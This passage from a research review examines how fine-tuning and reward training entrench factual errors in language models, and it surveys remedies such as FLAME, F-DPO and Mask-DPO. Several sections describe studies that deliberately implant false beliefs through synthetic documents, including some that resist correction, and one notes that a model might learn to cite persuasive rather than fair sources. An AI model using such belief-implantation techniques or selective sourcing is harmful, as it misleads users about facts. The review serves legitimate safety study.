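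They labelled both sets with FActScore, a program that splits an answer into individual factual claims and checks each against a reference corpus. GPT-3.5 was often right about subjects unfamiliar to Llama, so the first reward model learned to score detailed claims highly even when it couldn't check them, and it greatly overestimated the quality of answers on those subjects. Llama's own text on them was mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give such text lower scores.

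After SFT alone, 47% of the claims in biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second, more suspicious one. For plot summaries, the share rose from 45% to 54% and 80%, respectively. The second reward model led to fewer false claims than the first, while the number of true ones was about the same. When asked about *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the SFT model described a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the second reward model wrote only that it was a series of short films featuring puppets.

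### Better text, worse biographies

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, found the same problem while trying to make a model more accurate. In a pilot study, they had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieval, in which a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. They then fine-tuned the model separately on each set and tested both versions on 183 people, without retrieval. The table gives the FActScore (the percentage of claims that the corpus supports) and the average number of correct and wrong claims per biography.

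| Model | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Base model with retrieval | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| SFT on retrieval biographies | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| DPO on its own biographies, more accurate one preferred | 41.6 | 15.4 | 20.7 |
| DPO with retrieval biographies preferred to its own | 23.5 | 12.7 | 34.9 |

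The model wrote much more accurate biographies when its prompt included retrieved documents. But training it on those biographies made it less accurate than training it on the ones it had written without retrieval. Lin and colleagues think this is because the retrieved text contained facts that the model didn't know.

The SFT result is weak evidence for that explanation, because the difference was only 2.2 points. The DPO effect was much larger. During DPO, wrong claims rose from 23.7 to 34.9 per biography and correct claims fell slightly, so the model had learned to write in more detail without becoming more accurate.

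Facts the model didn't know may explain only part of the increase. In each of those pairs, the preferred biography came from the model with retrieval and the rejected one from the model alone. DPO could therefore reinforce anything that distinguished the two, including length and specific detail. The rejected biographies also contained true claims that the model could make from memory, and training would have made those less likely too. In the more successful DPO run, both biographies in each pair came from the model itself, so neither problem was as severe. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether retrieval biographies would have done less harm if they had contained only facts the model already knew.

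Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama 2 70B, a model ten times as large, when they fine-tuned it on general instructions instead of biographies. After SFT on human-written answers, its biographies scored 44.7 and contained 26.8 wrong claims on average. After SFT on the base model's own answers, they scored 48.5 and contained 20.6. Part of the difference in wrong claims comes from length, since the biographies from the model trained on human answers also contained more correct claims. A still larger model would already have learned more of the facts in any given set of demonstrations before SFT, which should reduce the problem unless its developers also chose more specialized demonstrations.

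### Closer to the reference, more often wrong

Developers could miss these errors if they only compare a fine-tuned model's answers with reference answers. In *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization*, Bhatt, Chinchure and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on two sets of demonstrations, the general-purpose Alpaca and the biomedical BioInstruct. They measured how closely its answers matched the reference answers in meaning, and had a GPT model judge whether the answers were factual. They also used a separate dataset to ask questions meant to fall outside the model's knowledge, and classified each reply as truthful, hallucinated or declined. The table shows the results of plain fine-tuning, with the share of declined questions calculated from the other two shares.

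| Measure | Alpaca, before → after | BioInstruct, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity to reference answers | 24.3 → 38.5 | 26.1 → 39.2 |
| Judge's score | 64.2 → 75.8 | 68.5 → 76.3 |
| Truthful | 34.4% → 36.7% | 36.2% → 38.3% |
| Hallucinated | 27.1% → 31.2% | 29.5% → 33.8% |
| Declined | 38.5% → 32.1% | 34.3% → 27.9% |

A developer who looked only at the first two rows would conclude that fine-tuning had simply improved the model. The judge was supposed to assess facts, but only on tasks like those the model had trained on, so it could miss a change in how the model handled unfamiliar questions.

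Most of that change came from the model admitting ignorance less often. After fine-tuning, it answered an additional 6% or so of all the questions, and roughly two thirds of the extra answers were hallucinated. Fine-tuning hardly affected how reliable its answers were overall, as the hallucinated share rose only from 44% to 46% with Alpaca and from 45% to 47% with BioInstruct.

According to The Decoder, Schulman predicted in 2023 that small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, as in the Alpaca recipe, would learn to hallucinate more often. Bhatt and colleagues' result fits this prediction, but they didn't sort the demonstrations by what the model already knew. The model may have declined to answer less often because few demonstrations included declining to answer, in which case demonstrations full of familiar facts could have had the same effect.

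## What happens when the reference text itself is false?

A demonstration containing a fact new to the model can teach it to guess, even when the fact is true. If the fact is false, the model also learns the falsehood. Falsehoods can also reach a model through a reference answer or a reference corpus. Experiments show that models adopt false claims from training documents and become less accurate when answer keys are wrong. For a false corpus, the argument rests mostly on how the reward works, because nobody seems to have tested the whole chain from the corpus to the model's answers. Isolated mistakes usually do limited damage, but errors are more dangerous when many texts repeat them or the model already tends to make them.

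### False claims in training text

Language models copy human misconceptions. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tested models on questions that many people answer wrongly because of myths or superstitions. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, probably because they had learned the misconceptions in their training text more thoroughly. Most of the models had no alignment fine-tuning, so the result helps explain where the errors come from but doesn't show how later training affects them.

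*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tests how firmly a model holds a false claim after fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on 24 false claims, usually one at a time. For each claim, they used 40,000 machine-written documents that treated it as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Some claims were invented but conceivable news events. Others were technical, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. A few were absurd, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

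Besides repeating the false claims, the trained models mostly gave answers consistent with them on related tasks, unless the claims were absurd. One claim was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To test it, the researchers asked for code for a smart oven and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

The models also continued to affirm most of the claims when challenged. Slocum and colleagues told them that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, but this lowered belief in the claims only slightly. When a second model pointed out contradictions in a four-turn debate, the trained models often responded with supporting details from the false documents. Longer reasoning made almost no difference in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one case, its reasoning included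 the common advice of 350°F but still ended at 450°F.

These tests come close to measuring resistance to correction, the third part of entrenchment, but they also show the limits of that resistance. After training on the gravity claim, a model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, yet marked it as false when asked to find the mistake in a passage. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were brittle in this way, while plausible ones held up well. The equal-time explanation of lift sounds plausible and contradicts nothing that most people know, so it would probably hold up as the Roman concrete claim did.

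Slocum and colleagues also trained a probe on the internal activations of a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from true statements. It detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones. They add that the model may still believe a claim the probe flags, because the probe may be picking up oddities in the machine-written documents.

A mistaken contractor would write far fewer than forty thousand documents about a single claim. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used the same number of documents for claims such as that Kansas voters had approved an abortion ban, which they had rejected. Using fewer documents, or mixing in unrelated text, affected how far the models adopted the claims. Both studies trained on documents rather than example answers to prompts, and neither used a reward, so they are the nearest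 available evidence on false demonstrations but not a direct test of them.

Alber and colleagues (2025) found that medical language models became more likely to produce harmful medical errors even when misinformation made up far less than 1% of their training text. The models' scores on standard medical benchmarks stayed about the same, so those tests would not have revealed the problem. The study examined pretraining text and provides little evidence about whether later fine-tuning would remove the errors.

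### Wrong answers in the key

Reinforcement learning with automatic checks gives a model 1 for matching the reference answer and 0 otherwise. A popular algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer the same question several times and measures how each reward compares with the group's average:

```
advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation
```

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about lift eight times, giving the correct deflection answer five times and the false equal-time answer three times, but the stored answer is the equal-time one. The average reward is 3/8, so each equal-time answer gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each deflection answer gets about −0.77. Training therefore makes the false answer more likely, even though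 most of the model's answers were correct.

If none of the eight answers had matched the wrong key, all of them would have scored 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, compared the two cases on 800 maths problems with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. In one set of runs they replaced correct labels with strings the model was unlikely ever to write, and in another with wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks and three broader ones.

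| Share of wrong labels | Maths: model never gives the wrong answer | Maths: model gives it | Broader tests: model never gives it | Broader tests: model gives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.8 | 24.8 | 27.7 | 27.7 |
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

When 90% of the labels were wrong answers that the model was unlikely to produce itself, it still improved a great deal, apparently by learning from the 80 correctly labelled problems, but it ended up worse than it began when 90% of the labels matched its own errors. At 50%, the two kinds of error had nearly the same effect on maths scores, although the gap on the broader tests was 8 points.

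The experiment is harsher than a real answer key in one respect, because Yang and colleagues took the wrong labels from the model's current answers, so the labels changed as the model did. A printed key doesn't change, so its error no longer earns rewards if the model stops giving that answer.

They also found that, early in training, accuracy rose at a similar rate on correctly and wrongly labelled problems, and fell behind on the wrongly labelled ones only later. They think practice on correctly labelled problems improves the methods the model uses on all of them, which gives some protection against wrong labels. This would probably help less with isolated facts, because learning where Marie Curie was born doesn't help a model work out where a little-known potter was born.

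### When the key contains the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined earlier claims that this kind of training tolerates bad labels. One claim rested on a set of supposedly wrong answers written by a Qwen model. Zhu and Kang checked the set and removed 16.4% of it because many of the answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had failed to recognize an equivalent answer.

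That left 12,769 problems whose stored answers were the model's own mistakes. After training on them, the model scored 8.5 to 10 points lower on maths benchmarks than after training on correct answers. It did no better than when the researchers rewarded it only for putting its answer in the required format.

Several measurements from these runs look like entrenchment. The model earned about two and a half times as much reward on the wrong answers as on the right ones, because it already tended to give the wrong ones. A developer watching only the reward would have thought the faulty run was going better. The model's output also became less varied, and given several attempts at each problem, it solved fewer problems than the base model, by up to 6.1 points. Zhu and Kang describe this as a confirmation bias loop, in which training rewards mistakes the model already tends to make and does little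 to encourage alternatives.

Human errors had a similar effect on accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions in English with database queries, and found that 372 of them (62%) needed correcting. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower when the models were trained on the original examples. They tested the models on a benchmark that other people had independently corrected, so errors in the test can't easily explain the gap.

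Errors are common in other answer keys too. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report wrong reference solutions for 11% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and errors in about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a dataset that marks individual steps in maths solutions. Even problems written by experts contain mistakes. In June 2026, the research institute Epoch AI released a corrected version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, that addressed errors in 42% of them. FrontierMath is a test and not training data, so its errors distorted scores without teaching models anything, but few training sets get as much expert attention.

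Wrong labels harm some models more than others. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen and Llama models with up to 90% of the labels wrong. Qwen models kept learning despite wrong labels in maths and science, which their earlier training had covered heavily. Qwen models got worse on graph problems, and Llama models got worse on maths, once half or more of the labels were wrong.

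Llama's training reward rose at about the same rate regardless of how many labels were wrong. Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that Llama was fitting the wrong labels. If the same holds for factual questions, a model that is already accurate on a subject could resist a few wrong reference answers, while a less accurate model would memorize them. The risk would then be greatest for obscure subjects, where errors in the reference answers are also hardest for reviewers to notice.

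### Random errors and repeated ones

Some studies find that models tolerate wrong rewards and others find that wrong rewards ruin them. Gupta and Joshi trace much of the disagreement to the kind of error each study used. Suppose a grader makes mistakes at random, accepting a share a of wrong answers and rejecting a share b of right ones:

```
average reward for a right answer  = 1 − b
average reward for a wrong answer  = a
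difference                         = 1 − a − b
```

With a and b both at 20%, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.2. The difference is 0.6, compared with 1 for a perfect grader, so the training signal is weaker but still favours right answers. Random variation in the marks averages out over many answers. The signal favours wrong answers only if a and b add up to more than 1.

In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model scored 72.0% on a maths test when researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and 75.9% when they reversed none. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Random errors can also lower final accuracy if the training budget is fixed. Accepting wrong answers does somewhat more harm than rejecting right ones. With the difference held at 0.3, a programming model scored 16.0 when most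 errors were wrongful rejections and 14.6 when most were wrongful acceptances. It scored 20.8 without errors.

By contrast, when the key contains a misconception, the grader always accepts the equal-time answer and rejects the deflection answer, no matter how many times the question is asked. For that question, a and b are both 1 and the difference is −1. The average error rate over the whole dataset could still be 1%, which would look harmless.

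A typing error in the answer key is also wrong every time the question comes up. But the next typing error will reward an unrelated wrong answer, so the two don't reinforce each other. The equal-time idea can turn up in questions about wings, sails and propellers, and each question pushes the model toward the same mistake.

Random errors stop cancelling out when they greatly outnumber the correct labels. Zhu and Kang also trained a model on maths problems whose stored answers were random numbers. Right and wrong answers alike almost never earn a reward in this setup, so a is close to 0, b is close to 1, and the difference in reward rate between right and wrong answers is about zero. The formula predicts that the model learns nothing, but it ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below the base model.

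*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of error in controlled experiments with two small models on arithmetic problems. Random grading errors mostly delayed learning. The researchers also had the grader accept any wrong answer that was close enough to the right one. Within about 50 steps, the grader was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave, and their true accuracy stalled below its usual level.

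Errors skewed in one direction could do more damage than a larger number of balanced ones. A grader that accepted wrong answers asymmetrically around the right one could make accuracy collapse, while a symmetric grader made strictly more mistakes but only made accuracy stall. The tasks were sums with decimals, so the analogy with factual misconceptions is loose. But the result undermines the idea that a developer can judge a reference by its error rate alone.

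Adding more graders may not help either, since they may all have learned the same misconception. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, provided only about as much information as two independent judges would.

The problem is similar when a model supplies its own reference answers by majority vote, as some developers have it do when they have no answer key. In one study, the majority answer was wrong on 26% of problems in a standard maths test and 73% in a harder one. In one training run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising. If a model usually gives the equal-time answer, majority voting would reward it each time it repeats that answer.

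### How a corpus-based factuality reward works

Few questions about the world come with a stored answer, and a long reply contains many claims. Developers can instead compute a reward by checking each claim against a reference corpus. Huang and Chen (2024), in *FACTALIGN*, used a procedure with four steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into short factual claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense on its own.
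2. For each claim, the language model writes a search query.
3. A search program returns the three most relevant passages from a copy of Wikipedia. It can do this twice for each claim.
4. The language model reads the passages and marks the claim "supported" or "not supported".

The simplest reward is factual precision, the share of claims that the corpus supports, as in FActScore. A model could get a perfect score by making one safe claim and stopping. Huang and Chen therefore combine precision with a measure of how much the reply says. If a user wants K claims and the reply makes n, then

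```
recall = n / K, up to a maximum of 1
F1     = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The reward can then be used in training in several ways. Lin and colleagues score several replies to the same prompt and form a preference pair from the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. The highest is the preferred answer and the lowest is the rejected one. They discard the pair if the two replies differ too much in how well they follow the instruction. Huang and Chen label whole replies and single sentences as good or bad. A reply is good if its F1 is above 0.75, and a sentence is good only if the corpus supports every claim in it.

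This procedure checks claims only against the corpus. Huang and Chen point out that a "supported" mark means Wikipedia supports the claim, not that it is true everywhere.

### One misconception in the corpus

Suppose the corpus is a collection of old school textbooks that teach the equal-time explanation of lift, which Wikipedia calls a fallacy. A model writes two explanations of how a wing works. Each makes ten claims, and only the tenth differs between them. The other nine are true and supported by the textbooks.

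| | Equal-time answer | Deflection answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tenth claim | The air above must reach the back at the same time as the air below | The air above reaches the back first |
| True claims | 9 out of 10 | 10 out of 10 |
| Supported claims | 10 out of 10 | 9 out of 10 |

The equal-time answer scores 1.0 and the deflection answer 0.9. If these are the highest and lowest scores, the equal-time answer becomes the preferred one in a pair meant to make the model more factual.

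DPO would learn mainly from the tenth claim, because the two answers share the other nine, and shared claims contribute little to the difference that DPO widens. As with a close vote between raters, the pair doesn't record the size of the gap, so scores of 10 and 9 count as much as scores of 10 and 0.

If the score serves directly as the reward in RLHF, the size of the gap does matter. Under the formula for ideally optimized RLHF, a gap of 0.1 raises the equal-time answer's share from 40% to 52% at λ = 5 and to 64% at λ = 10.

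If the user wants ten claims, Huang and Chen's method gives the equal-time answer an F1 of 1.0 and the deflection answer 0.95. Both are above 0.75, so the method labels both replies good. But at the sentence level, it would label the true tenth claim bad and the false one good.

Looking up several passages guards against accidental errors. Suppose that each passage has a 10% chance of being wrong about something, independently of the others. The chance that at least two out of three are wrong is then

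```
3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%
```

If all three textbooks copied the explanation from the same older book, they are right or wrong together, and the chance is back to 10%. A misconception gets into many books because authors copy one another, so a count of supporting passages overstates the evidence for it. The search query may add to the problem, because a query based on the claim that two streams of air must meet again will tend to find pages that repeat the claim, along with some that explain why it is wrong.

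A corpus can also mislead because it is out of date. The copy of Wikipedia that Huang and Chen used dates from December 2021. It would not support a true claim about a later event, but it would still support an outdated claim about who holds an office.

Testing with the same corpus hides these errors. For one of their main evaluations, Huang and Chen replaced the usual web search with their Wikipedia search because web search cost too much. They report that this made little difference to the results, which is probably true for most claims. But wherever the corpus is wrong, the training reward and the test would be wrong in the same way. A model that had learned the equal-time explanation would get a higher factuality score than one that had unlearned it.

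The evidence for this chain is partly direct and partly inferred. The scorer follows its corpus by design. Zhu and Kang's experiments show that a wrong reference can strengthen a model's existing mistakes, though the references were maths answers, not supporting passages. Nobody seems to have put a known misconception into a corpus, trained a model on the resulting reward and measured whether the model asserted the misconception more often or defended it more firmly. Some effect is likely, but its size is unknown. Most claims in a corpus such as Wikipedia are true, so the same reward can reduce errors overall while entrenching a few.

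Models that choose their own sources create a further risk. In 2021, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues described WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and quoted pages to support its answers. Human raters compared the answers, and the researchers warned that a more capable model might learn to pick sources that raters find convincing, even if those sources don't reflect the evidence fairly. They had not observed this behavior. In the wing example, such a model might quote a clearly illustrated page about equal times instead of a dull but accurate one.

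### Looking up a falsehood and learning one

Chatbots with web search can repeat false claims from a page they were never trained on. In 2025, NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported that leading chatbots often repeated false claims from the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites, and sometimes cited its pages. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) ran their own audit and found that such answers were much less common. In their view, chatbots referred to the network mainly on topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered.

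Audits of this kind record a chatbot's answers on a given day. If an answer cites one of the network's pages, the chatbot probably found the claim by searching. To test whether the model had also learned it, an auditor would have to ask the same question with search turned off. Even if the model repeated the claim, it might have come from the pretraining data rather than alignment fine-tuning.

The distinction affects how easily a developer can correct the error. Slocum and colleagues also put their false claims in the prompts of models that had not been fine-tuned on them. These models used the claims in related tasks about as readily as the fine-tuned ones did, but often abandoned them when challenged. Search results also reach a model through its prompt. If they have the same effect, a false page can make an answer wrong, but the user has a fair chance of correcting the chatbot by challenging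 it, and the error goes away once the search engine drops the page. A claim the model learned in training would persist even if the user challenged it and the page was removed.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to fine-tune a model to treat any false claim in its prompt as though it had learned the claim in its original training. A single fine-tuning run, on documents about many false claims, came close to separate training on each claim in some tests and fell short in others. The effect kept growing as the researchers added more claims to the training set. They produced this effect deliberately, to build models for safety research. Ordinary fine-tuning also rewards models for staying faithful to the documents they receive, which might make them somewhat less critical of false ones, but the experiment doesn't test that.

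Fine-tuning can also teach a model errors that came from retrieved documents. Some developers have models write demonstrations using such documents, as Lin and colleagues did in their pilot study. If one of the documents is propaganda, the resulting answer may look well sourced, and SFT would train the next model to give it from memory. This risk is plausible but has no documented case, since the audits don't trace any claim from a retrieved document through SFT to a later model's answers.

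## Which changes to training reduce the problem, and what do they cost?

Several changes to training make models more accurate or less overconfident, but each has drawbacks. Models trained for accuracy often give less detail, models rewarded for abstaining when uncertain may decline questions they could have answered, and any method that checks facts passes on its checker's mistakes. The right change also depends on the source of the error. Better preference labels won't necessarily stop a model from guessing, and rewarding caution doesn't correct an error that the grader also makes.

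### Training on answers the model can support

Much of this work builds on *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), in which Tian and colleagues had a model write several answers to a prompt, scored them for accuracy and used DPO to favour the more accurate ones. Because the model wrote all the answers itself, training didn't push it to state facts it had never learned. But when Lin and colleagues optimized for accuracy alone in a similar way, their model followed instructions less well than one with standard training. They designed a method called FLAME to improve both accuracy and instruction following.

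FLAME first has a language model separate the training prompts that need facts, such as a request for a brief history of coffee, from those that don't, such as a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon. For SFT, it keeps the human-written answers to prompts that don't need facts. For each prompt that does, the base model writes ten answers after seeing five similar prompts with human answers. The model can then copy the form of the human answers while drawing the content from its pretraining.

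The DPO stage uses two scores, one for how well an answer follows the instruction and one for the share of its claims that retrieved documents support. Each score produces its own preference pairs, and the factuality pairs cover only factual prompts. Lin and colleagues compared FLAME with standard training (SFT on human answers, then DPO on the instruction score alone). The table shows results for biographies written by Llama 2 70B. For the win rate, GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 general prompts with the standard model's.

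| Training | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims | Win rate against standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human answers | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 | 27.1% |
| Standard (human SFT, instruction DPO) | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Human SFT, factuality DPO only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME, SFT stage only | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 | 29.1% |
| FLAME, both stages | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

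Standard DPO made the model much better at following instructions, but also wordier. Its biographies grew 22% longer and contained, on average, 3.5 more correct claims and 8.2 more wrong ones. On a broader set of factual prompts, the share of correct claims rose slightly, from 38.6% to 41.6%, but the number of wrong claims per answer also rose, from 29.0 to 34.6.

FLAME's biographies scored 5.6 points higher than the standard model's and contained 6.5 fewer wrong claims. Its win rate of 51.2% is too close to even to show that FLAME is more helpful, but it suggests that the extra accuracy did not make the model less helpful. Most of the gain came from the SFT stage, since FLAME's SFT followed by standard DPO already scored 46.3.

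FLAME reduces the errors caused by training for detail but does not eliminate them. Its DPO stage raised the number of wrong claims from 19.5 to 28.5, slightly more than after SFT on human answers alone. On obscure subjects, the model avoids errors by saying less. When asked about the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, the standard model wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while the FLAME model wrote a shorter one.

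The method can also preserve errors that the model already makes, because the SFT stage doesn't check the model's own answers for accuracy. If a base model gives the equal-time explanation of lift 40% of the time, about 40% of its demonstrations on the subject would contain it. The factuality pairs could correct this later, but only if the retrieved documents contain the right explanation. The method also depends on sorting text well. When Lin and colleagues tried to exempt sentences such as "Of course" from fact-checking, the FActScore in one comparison fell from 45.0 to 42.9, probably because the model that picked out those sentences made mistakes.

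### Correcting the preference labels

A more direct remedy is to change the labels when raters prefer false answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan et al., 2026) describes F-DPO, which uses GPT-4o-mini to mark every answer in a preference dataset as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them, so the factual answer becomes the preferred one. For example, a rater's vote for the equal-time explanation of lift would become a vote for the deflection explanation.

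F-DPO also gives extra weight to pairs in which only the preferred answer is factual:

```
loss = −log σ( (1/λ) · [ gap − k·d ] )
```

Here the gap is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one. For pairs with one factual and one hallucinated answer, d is 1. For all other pairs d is 0, and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. The constant k sets how large a gap the loss requires, and k was 100 in the main experiments.

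Chaduvula and colleagues tested seven models that had already received some alignment fine-tuning. The table shows the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality.

| Model | Before | After ordinary DPO | After F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
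| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, and better than the starting model on all but the smaller Gemma. Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less factual. This seems to be direct evidence of entrenchment, although the dataset may have contained more preferred falsehoods than ordinary preference data would, because the researchers added invented errors and balanced the different kinds of pair.

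Swapping the labels accounts for only part of the improvement. For Qwen3 8B, swapping alone lowered the rate from 30.2% to 28.0%, while the extra weight alone lowered it to 15.0%. But for Gemma 2 9B, swapping alone gave the lowest rate, 6.4%. Both changes need pairs where one answer is factual and the other isn't. If both answers are false, F-DPO still trains on the rater's preference, so it may teach the model the more appealing of two errors. Removing such pairs helped two of the five models tested and hurt the other three.

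The largest weakness of the F-DPO study is that GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results. If GPT-4o-mini labels a misconception as true, F-DPO will replace correct labels with wrong ones, and the trained model will then score better for learning them. Chaduvula and colleagues found a correlation of 0.8 between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and people's, which is good but leaves room for shared errors. A separate test on TruthfulQA is reassuring because the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on questions with one correct option rose from 50.0% to 58.5% after F-DPO, but fell to 47.2% after ordinary DPO.

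F-DPO could also make the model more certain of its remaining errors. In ordinary DPO, the push towards the preferred answer weakens as the gap between the two answers grows. With k at 100, F-DPO still pushes as hard at a gap of 100 as ordinary DPO does at the start if only one answer in the pair is factual. By then, the preferred answer's relative odds would have grown by a factor of e¹⁰⁰. Such extreme certainty is harmless on a pair that GPT-4o-mini has labelled correctly, but it might carry over to questions the model can't answer.

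### Learning sentence by sentence

Even a mostly accurate preferred answer may contain false sentences, and ordinary DPO rewards them along with the true ones. It also penalizes true sentences in the rejected answer. *Mask-DPO* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by using a trained annotator model to mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. Training then uses only the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

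After Mask-DPO training, the share of correct sentences in Llama 3.1 8B's answers to new questions rose from 49.2% to 77.5%. Ordinary DPO on whole answers, with the same annotator, reached 68.4%. However, the annotator that marked the training sentences also produced these scores. When Gu and colleagues scored the same answers with FActScore instead, the original model got 19.4, ordinary DPO 23.4 and Mask-DPO 25.6. The ranking stayed the same, but the gains were much smaller.

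The table shows results for biographies, a task the models were not trained on. For comparison, the researchers ran Tian and colleagues' method on the same model.

| Llama 3.1 8B | FActScore | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 30.3 | 16.8 | 31.6 |
| Tian and colleagues' method | 38.0 | 15.9 | 24.0 |
| Mask-DPO | 39.4 | 12.2 | 15.2 |

Mask-DPO halved the number of wrong claims but also removed more than a quarter of the correct ones. That trade suits someone who would act on a wrong claim, but not someone who wants a complete account and plans to check it. The older method scored almost as high and kept nearly all the correct claims, but it left more of the wrong ones.

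Gu and colleagues also tried generating the preferred answers with a reference document in the prompt and the rejected ones without it. The share of correct sentences fell to 39.4%, below the original model's. Training on Lin and colleagues' retrieval biographies similarly reduced accuracy. Penalties for true claims can't be the main reason for the drop in Gu and colleagues' experiment, because Mask-DPO doesn't impose them. The preferred answers may have contained facts the model didn't know, or training may have taught the model to write in more detail than its knowledge supported.

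The training also helped on topics it had not covered. With the same number of questions, 69.0% of the model's sentences were correct after training that covered all 2,682 training topics once, compared with 65.0% after training that covered a third of them three times. Training on topics that the model represented as similar to the test topics helped most. Developers may therefore not need to correct every fact separately. Gu and colleagues suggest that training changed how the model's knowledge is organized, but the model may just have learned to leave out low-confidence claims.

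FACTALIGN, Huang and Chen's corpus-based method, also learns from single sentences, but it rewards detail as well as accuracy, so it has the opposite trade-off. The table shows results on prompts that ask for as much detail as possible. Wrong claims are estimated from the averages.

| Model | Supported claims | Claims per answer | Wrong claims (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 77.4% → 79.6% | 67 → 135 | 15 → 28 |
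| Phi-3 Mini | 74.4% → 78.3% | 82 → 107 | 21 → 23 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71.9% → 78.5% | 122 → 133 | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's score on the combined measure of precision and quantity rose from 61.7 to 86.5, mostly because its answers contained twice as many claims, including nearly twice as many unsupported ones. Llama's answers were already long, and its gain came mainly from accuracy. Huang and Chen could shift the balance between precision and quantity by changing the mix of training examples, so developers can choose which to favor.

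Training on sentences is no safer than training on whole answers if the checker is wrong. Suppose the checker's corpus contains the equal-time explanation, and the two ten-claim answers about wings again differ only in the tenth claim. Mask-DPO would reinforce all ten sentences of the equal-time answer. In the other answer, it would penalize only the deflection sentence, which is true but contradicts the corpus.

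### Rewarding an honest "I don't know"

Better labels don't change the incentive to guess. A simple way to change it is to give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If the model's best answer has a probability p of being right, then

```
expected reward for answering   = p × 1 − (1 − p) × c
expected reward for abstaining  = 0
```

Answering pays when p − c + pc is above zero, which rearranges to

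```
p > c / (1 + c)
```

With no penalty for a wrong answer, any chance of being right is enough to justify answering. A penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Kang and colleagues' experiment used rewards of 2 for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.5 and sets the threshold at 60%. A random guess among four options, with a 25% chance of being right, fell well short of that.

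TruthRL, a method from 2025, uses such a three-way reward with the GRPO algorithm, according to Bhatt and colleagues. A small example shows what the third value changes. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, once correctly and five times wrongly, and says "I don't know" the other two times. The table shows the advantage of each reply:

| Reply | Advantage if errors earn 0 | Advantage if errors earn −1 |
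|---|---|---|
| Correct | +2.65 | +2.12 |
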